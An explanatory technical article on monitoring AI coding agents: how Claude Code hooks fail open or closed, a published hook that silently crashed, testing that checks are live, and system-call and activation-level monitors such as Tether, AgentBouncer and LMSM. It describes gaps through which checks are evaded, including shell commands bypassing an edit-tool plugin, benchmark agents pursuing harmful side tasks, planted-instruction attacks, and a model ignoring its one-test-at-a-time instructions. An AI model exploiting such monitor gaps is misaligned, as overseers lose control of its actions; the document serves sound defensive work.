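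The last row of the table is the hardest failure to notice. Instead of signalling a refusal through its exit code, a script can exit with 0 and print its verdict in JSON, a structured text format. On some computers the shell prints a greeting whenever it starts, and this text ends up in front of the verdict. Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the refusal, without counting this as a failure. According to Anthropic's guide, the problem shows up only in the debug log, a detailed record for troubleshooting. A script that refuses with exit code 2 avoids the problem, because that code blocks the call whatever the script prints.

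`onFailure` also cannot detect a script that fails but still exits with 0. One of Anthropic's example scripts blocks commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files. It uses a separate program, jq, to extract the command from the event. On a computer without jq, the script would get an empty command, find nothing to block and exit with 0. A safer script would refuse the call if it could not read the command.

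### Defaults that differ between checks

Whether a failed check lets a tool call through depends on how the check runs. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build Claude Code into their own applications and write checks as functions, called callbacks. If a callback takes too long, Claude Code blocks the tool call, according to Anthropic's documentation. But if the callback crashes or returns nothing, the call continues unless the developer has set `onFailure` to "block". If a version of Claude Code doesn't support this setting, the session fails at startup, so the developer can't wrongly assume the protection is active.

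A check that calls a tool on an MCP server has no `onFailure` setting. If the server is not connected, the agent's call goes ahead. If Claude Code cannot read the server's answer, for example because the answer is too large, it refuses the agent's call.

On Windows without Git Bash, a script that fails while checking a tool call can block the call by default. If the developer later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same script starts to fail open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly gives the same result with or without Git Bash.

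### Refusals that have no effect

A readable refusal at `PreToolUse` blocks the call in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, even if other checks allow the call. Anthropic describes one exception, in which a plugin that runs inside the harness can approve a call that a `PreToolUse` check has blocked. This can happen when the computer has no administrator settings and the session does not use a login for a Team or Enterprise plan.

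The same refusal may do nothing at other events. Suppose the developer moves the deployment script from `PreToolUse` to `PermissionRequest`, where a check can also stop a tool call. The script still runs and exits with 2, but Claude Code does not treat exit codes as refusals at that event and shows the user the usual permission prompt. To refuse there, the script has to return a structured decision. At `StopFailure`, which fires after the model service fails, Claude Code discards any verdict because the turn is already over.

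A check at `Stop` can keep the agent working until it has run the tests, but Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight continuations in a row without a tool call. This limit, which the developer can raise, keeps the session from running forever if the agent can never meet the check's condition.

### Whether to fail open or closed

Failures that look rare can still affect many sessions. Suppose a check fails open once in 1,000 calls, at random and independently each time. The probability that a session of 400 calls includes at least one unchecked call is

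> 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

To bring this down to 1% of sessions, the check could fail only about once in 40,000 calls. Most unchecked calls would be harmless, because most calls break no rule. If each session included one forbidden deployment, the check would miss about one in 1,000 of these deployments. But failures are often not independent. A mistyped path disables the check for every call, and an overloaded computer may cause many timeouts at once.

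If the same check fails closed, 33% of sessions include at least one call that the harness refuses because of a fault. The agent can retry after a brief fault, but a lasting one stops all work that needs the check until somebody repairs it. That is a large disruption for a check that only formats code or sends a notification, as many hooks do.

Anthropic gives another reason why `onFailure` has no effect at events where a block keeps the agent working, such as `Stop`. The model "can't repair a hook that won't run", so sending the agent back to work would only waste model calls.

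The argument for failing closed is strongest when an action is hard to undo. Refusing a deployment causes some delay, but an unwanted deployment may reach customers before anyone reads the error notice. In an unattended session, nobody may be watching for the notice. Failing closed also makes a hidden fault interrupt the work, so people are more likely to fix it. Because `onFailure` applies to each check separately, a developer can let the formatter fail open and make the deployment check fail closed.

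### A check that crashed on every call

*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) presents a tool that prepares a specification of an existing web application so that a coding agent can rebuild it. The tool also supplies hooks, one of which was meant to stop the agent from writing files for which the specification had no tests. Fawcett at first called this rule "unbypassable".

Fawcett withdrew the claim in October 2026. The script in the published hook had crashed on every call, and Claude Code had treated each crash as a non-blocking error, so no published version enforced the rule until a correction on September 22. The project's 566 unit tests had not revealed the fault. All the refusals in the report came from separate hooks that Fawcett had built for the experiments.

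#### Hooks and subagents

The report also says that a subagent never uses the hooks of the folder it works in. Anthropic's reference says that configured hooks also run inside subagents. These statements are compatible because they concern different settings files. A subagent inherits the hooks of the session that started it, but Claude Code does not load additional hooks from a folder just because a subagent works there.

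Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in the folder `projects` and asks a subagent to work in `projects/shop`. A deployment check in the settings of `projects` fires for the subagent's calls, but a check in the settings of `projects/shop` does not, because the session never loaded those settings. To make the second check fire, the developer can start a separate session in `projects/shop`, or define the check in personal or administrator settings that apply to both folders.

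In three of Fawcett's trials with subagents, a hook was meant to update a small file, called a heartbeat, each time it ran. Fawcett checked for the file every 20 seconds, and it never appeared. The written instructions told the agent, Claude Haiku, to work on one failing test at a time. In two of the trials, it instead wrote 15 files in a single burst, which took 69 seconds in one trial and 27 in the other. Even if the hooks had run, they would not have prevented this, because the list of forbidden files was empty. The trials therefore show how the model behaved with written instructions alone.

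#### Active and inactive hooks

Another experiment compared active hooks with hooks that only logged. It ran the model nemotron-3.5-lightning-free in OpenCode, where Fawcett had rebuilt the rules as a plugin. A third group received the original source code and a single prompt, with no specification or hooks. The table shows how many attempts each of three trials needed before the agent finished a valid run.

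| Condition | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Specification and active hooks | 2, 1, 1 |
| Specification and hooks that only log | 1, 2, 1 |
| Source code and a single prompt | 3, 6, 8 |

The specification seems to have helped, although three trials per group is limited evidence. Turning the hooks on made almost no difference, but they had nothing to stop, since the agent never tried to write a forbidden file in any of the six trials with a specification. The 19 forbidden files were all web pages, and the tests the agent had to pass concerned other parts of the application.

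To test whether the hooks could block anything, Fawcett told an agent to change protected files in four further trials. The hooks blocked both attempts that used the file-editing tools, but both attempts through the shell succeeded because the plugin examined only calls to the editing tools. Fawcett suggests also making the protected files read-only in the file system, which would block both kinds of attempt unless the agent changed the permissions first.

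### Testing that a check is live

A session without violations looks the same whether the check works, is missing or has nothing to block. The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to have the agent attempt a violation. Anthropic's guide suggests asking the agent to add a comment to a protected `.env` file and confirming that Claude Code blocks the edit. For the deployment rule, the developer could set up a harmless target, have the agent edit a file, and ask it to deploy there without running the tests.

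Planting one violation tests all seven conditions together, but only for one configuration. The developer should repeat the test in a subagent, in an unattended session, on each operating system the team uses, and after every upgrade. The developer can also break the check on purpose. Anthropic's example points the settings to a missing script and asks the agent to run `ls`. If `onFailure` is set to "block", the harness should block the command. The equivalent test for a callback is to make the function raise an error.

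Planted violations are good for finding permanent faults, such as a wrong path or filter, but not rare ones. A check that fails once in 1,000 calls would probably pass a hundred such tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that level, the developer would need about 3,000 planted violations without a failure.

A heartbeat shows whether a check is running during ordinary work. Fawcett's heartbeat file records the time of the latest run and the number of runs so far, so a missing file or a count that stops rising is a warning. A check that never loaded and one that crashed before writing the file produce the same warning, so the heartbeat does not reveal the cause. It also does not show whether a refusal by the check would stop the agent's action.

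Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier, which a check can store with its verdict. After the session, the developer can find both problems by comparing these records with the tool calls that ran.

| Check's verdict | Did the tool run? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | The check worked as intended |
| Refuse | No | The refusal was binding |
| Refuse | Yes | The check fired without binding |
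| None | Yes | The call went unchecked |

If 400 tool calls ran and the check recorded verdicts for only 399 of them, one call went unchecked, and its identifier shows which one it was. A call that the check allowed but that never ran needs no alarm, because a permission rule or the user may have refused it afterwards.

The list of tools that ran needs to come from a source other than the check, because a check that fails to fire leaves no record of the call it missed. The session transcript can supply the list, but only after the session ends, because Claude Code may write to it with a delay. For deployments, the deployment service's log is better because it does not depend on the harness.

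Claude Code's debug log helps explain any gaps. Since version 2.1.296, it has recorded whether each script that checks a tool call ended with an exit code, timed out, was cancelled or failed to start. A script can exit with code 0 even if Claude Code has not interpreted its verdict correctly, so the developer still has to compare the check's refusals with the tool calls that ran.

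## Effects that a tool-call event does not describe

Premise 6 is that the event describes the effect well enough to judge it. When the agent in the bug fix proposes `npm test`, the check receives the shell tool's name and the two-word command. The command then starts the test program, which may start dozens of others, and these open files, write to the disk and connect to the network. The loop stays in TOOL and the harness emits no further event until the command returns.

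An effect can escape the description in five ways.

| Where the effect or its cause lies | What a check before the tool call receives | Where more is visible |
|---|---|---|
| In programs that the command starts | The text of the command | The operating system |
| In processes that continue after the call | The text of the command that started them | The operating system, if tracing continues |
| On a provider's or another agent's machine | At most the request | The other machine |
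| In harmful content of a permitted call | The content, but not its meaning | A reviewer who knows what the content is for |
| In the model's reasoning | Only the tool call that results | The software that runs the model |

### What a check learns about a shell command

Some tool-call events are more informative than others. When the agent uses Claude Code's editing tool, the check receives the file's full path and the text of the change. When the agent uses the shell, the check has to infer the effects from the command.

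Developers can attach a condition to a hook, such as `Bash(rm *)`, so that the harness runs the check only for matching commands. If the harness can't determine which commands the text contains, it runs the check anyway. Anthropic still calls this filter "best-effort" and tells developers to put strict prohibitions in the permission system. But a permission rule for the shell also matches the text of a command, not what a program does once it is running.

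After a shell command runs, Claude Code can, in some configurations, give the `PostToolUse` check a list of the files in a Git repository that changed while the command ran. Anthropic recommends using the list to find what to review, not to enforce a policy. The list can miss a change or include one that another program made at the same time, and it omits files that Git ignores.

Network access has a similar gap. If a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach the network, the harness may prompt the user for permission, but it does not run `PermissionRequest` checks for that prompt. The prompt can trigger a check only through a notification, which the check cannot block.

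### Inferring actions from system calls

Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs and connect to the network, so a monitor at that level receives these requests whatever command led to them. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use them to work out what a shell command does before it has any lasting effect. Tether handles each command in three steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system. A tracing program records the system calls, and a proxy holds back network requests.
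2. It translates the record into abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. There are eleven types.
3. A monitor compares these actions with a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The monitor keeps a label σ(f) for each file or network address f, and a label T for everything the agent has read so far. For confidentiality, the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a ⊔ b means the stricter of a and b. Slightly simplified, three of the update rules are:

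> read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
>
> write f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
>
> copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

In the paper's example, an agent may read a company's list of servers but may not send it to an outside site.

| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server list over the report | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
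| Upload the report | Upload | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check based only on each command's text would give the same result for both. Tether also blocks the last upload if the list has passed through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

System calls do not show how a program used what it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the two have nothing in common. This causes some false alarms but keeps Tether from missing a data flow.

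Developers write the policy in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved that seven statements about it hold for runs of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that the monitor refuses every request for higher privileges once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data.

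These proofs cover sequences of abstract actions. They don't prove that the sequence matches what the command did, which Gu and Zhu's transfer theorem assumes (assumption A2). The researchers tested this by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out with randomly chosen shell commands, and comparing Tether's verdicts and labels with the correct ones. The tests helped them find and fix bugs, but can't show that none remain.

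Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. In some runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its normal one.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each call, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, it blocked 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones. Neither version detected attacks inside scripts, because the command line does not show what a script does.

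Tether's 100% applies only to runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a type that Tether models. It excludes 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs, where judging what the agent was doing would have required understanding the content. It also excludes runs that used background processes or databases. A stricter policy that forbids both would intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but it would also stop harmless work, and many software projects need a database.

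The false-alarm rates are probably optimistic too, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not requested. Another 17 came from reads of confidential files, for example by `grep -r`, which searches a folder by opening every file in it. The system calls do not show whether the agent used the confidential files it read.

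Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, then at the combined rate of 4.7%, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one.

### Deciding on each system call

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead runs the command on the real system and pauses it at supervised system calls. The kernel passes each of these calls to AgentBouncer, which allows or refuses it before it takes effect. A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, so the program can often continue without it. In one test, a tool for validating patches also tried to delete a system file that stores group passwords. Nothing in the tool call suggested this. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

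An average coding task required about 28,000 decisions about whether to allow an action. A preset profile of 60 entries, which allows actions such as running system programs and reading shared libraries, settled 96.7% of them. Stored decisions from earlier in the same run settled almost all the rest. A language model, called the arbiter, made the remaining 7.8 decisions per task. Without the profile and the stored decisions, the arbiter would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

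The arbiter receives the system call, the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. It refuses unsafe system calls, and the less necessary a call seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's startup file may be acceptable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but not if the task is to update a README.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real bug fixes and attempted each goal in four ways: instructions planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the computer, and malicious code in the project. The table shows the results for these 340 attacks, except for the last column, which comes from separate runs without attacks.

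| Defense | What it judges | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a classifier | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they run | 10.6% | 72.9% |

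LlamaGuard-Tool stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent could hardly work. AgentSentinel acted too late in 24 attacks, where the full damage occurred even though it killed the program. The comparison with Drift and AgentSpec is less exact, because Joos and Pradel had to adapt both to an agent that uses a shell.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute. Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that were not clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file.

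### Choosing a layer

A system-call monitor misses fewer effects than a check on tool calls, but it has less information about an action's purpose. Installing a software package and sending a private file to a stranger can both appear as an encrypted connection to an IP address. AgentBouncer therefore routes network traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the arbiter can judge the full URL and the content.

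Both systems also use information from higher layers. A write to auth.ts is the same type of system call whether it fixes a bug or introduces one. AgentBouncer's arbiter receives the task and the tool call, and Tether's policy includes folders and sites that the researchers took from each task description. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentBouncer without the arbiter, so that it refused everything outside the preset profile. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks because it could not save changes to files.

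However, an attacker may be able to influence the information from higher layers. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of cases through the two routes that planted instructions in the user's task, compared with 7.1% through the other two.

The right layer for a check therefore depends on the rule. The deployment rule belongs at the tool call, where a check can recognize a deployment and look up whether the tests have passed. A rule that no program may read the deployment key belongs at the system call, because it must cover every program, whatever its reason for reading the key. A sandbox, which the transfer theorem relies on, can enforce such fixed rules without a model.

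### Processes that continue after the call

A command can leave a program running after it returns. When the model starts a subagent in the background, Claude Code's tool call returns immediately, so `PostToolUse` shows only that the work has started. The list of changed files does not cover background commands either.

At `Stop`, Claude Code gives the check a list of background tasks still in progress, so the check can distinguish a finished session from one that is waiting. Because the list comes from the harness's own register of tasks, it may not include a program that a test script left running.

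Tether pauses programs that are still running when their command ends, and the policy determines whether they may continue. Because Tether stops tracing at that point, the policy must either block these programs or let them run untraced. Sistla and colleagues suggest tracing everything in the agent's container, the isolated environment where it works.

Some effects begin only after the session ends. For example, the agent may change a script that a build server runs overnight. Joos and Pradel note that such a change may not look unsafe when the agent makes it. A check on the build server just before the script runs could still stop it.

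### Work on other machines

When an agent calls a tool on a remote MCP server, the check before the call receives the request and a later check can read the reply, but neither receives a record of what the server does in between. A system-call monitor on the developer's computer records only the network traffic. The same is true of the web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers. If the agent delegates work to another company's agent, only that company's harness emits events for the second agent's tool calls.

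A check can still depend on which server the agent is using. Claude Code supplies the MCP server's name and the source of its definition, such as a plugin or the user's settings. Anthropic advises developers to base trust on the source, not the name. Any further detail has to come from the other machine, through a log or a check that its operator provides.

Companies that move their agents to another machine also have to move the checks. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read the developer's personal settings file, so a deployment check defined only in that file will not run in those sessions.

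A database poses the same problem even when it runs on the developer's computer, because a separate program carries out the agent's queries. Tether can detect and block the connection, but it does not model what the queries do. Sistla and colleagues propose translating the queries themselves into abstract actions, which would let a policy track data from one table to another.

### Harmful content in permitted arguments

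Sometimes the event contains all the relevant text, but the check cannot evaluate it. Suppose the agent's edit to auth.ts fixes the login bug but also makes the program accept expired passwords. The check receives the whole edit, but the existing tests pass and the deployment rule allows the release.

Moving to a lower layer can make this worse. AgentBouncer's arbiter receives the name of the file a program is about to change, but not the new text. Of the 20 attempts to write malicious code into the shell's startup file, five succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the arbiter the text as well.

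The reviewer also has to know what the code should do. A test for expired passwords would catch the fault in auth.ts, and a person or a language model reviewing the change might notice it. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a trusted classifier could translate content into abstract actions that Tether's policy can check. The policy could then forbid an action such as "weakens a login check", but the guarantee would depend on the classifier's accuracy.

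### Reasoning inside a model call

The harness emits no event while the model works out its response. A monitor may be able to read any reasoning the model writes out, but a model can also reason without writing everything out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before their release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The model's computation still produces activations, the numbers from which it generates each token. The harness does not normally receive these, but the software that runs the model can read them.

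Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, place hooks in this software. Their framework, LMSM, is modeled on Linux Security Modules. In LMSM, detectors turn activations into scores, for example for instructions on breaking into computers. A policy then determines which scores lead to a refusal. The shared part of the framework has three duties:

- It keeps each score with the right request, although the server processes many users' requests together.
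- It runs the evaluations that the policy requires and records whether each one took place.
- It releases the model's text only as the results allow.

If an evaluation fails to run when it should, LMSM releases a fixed refusal instead of the text. In 37,488 test requests, no score or decision reached the wrong request. When Zhang and colleagues removed the code that keeps requests apart, one policy released 878 responses it would otherwise have refused. With the framework intact and the server's usual optimizations on, the server kept at least 96% of its normal speed with each detector they tested.

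A kernel hook receives the operation itself. When a program asks to delete a file, the hook can identify the file and block the deletion. If a rule forbids anyone from deleting that file, the request definitely breaks it. An LMSM detector instead produces a score that tends to be higher when the model is writing harmful text. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some harmful responses may score below it and some harmless ones above it.

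Zhang and colleagues measured both errors with the small model Qwen3-4B, using a policy that evaluated each response once, after 64 tokens. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that led to a harmful response fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. On a separate set of harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. A policy that checked more often, after every token, had higher error rates, 5.5% on HarmBench and 5.2% on the harmless requests.

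The experiments covered single requests, not agents that use tools. An agent's tool calls would be part of the text that LMSM releases, so LMSM could withhold a proposed call before the harness received it. Transition t2, which a check in the harness can only observe, would then be controllable for whoever runs the model. The harness would still need its own check for harmful proposals that scored below the threshold.
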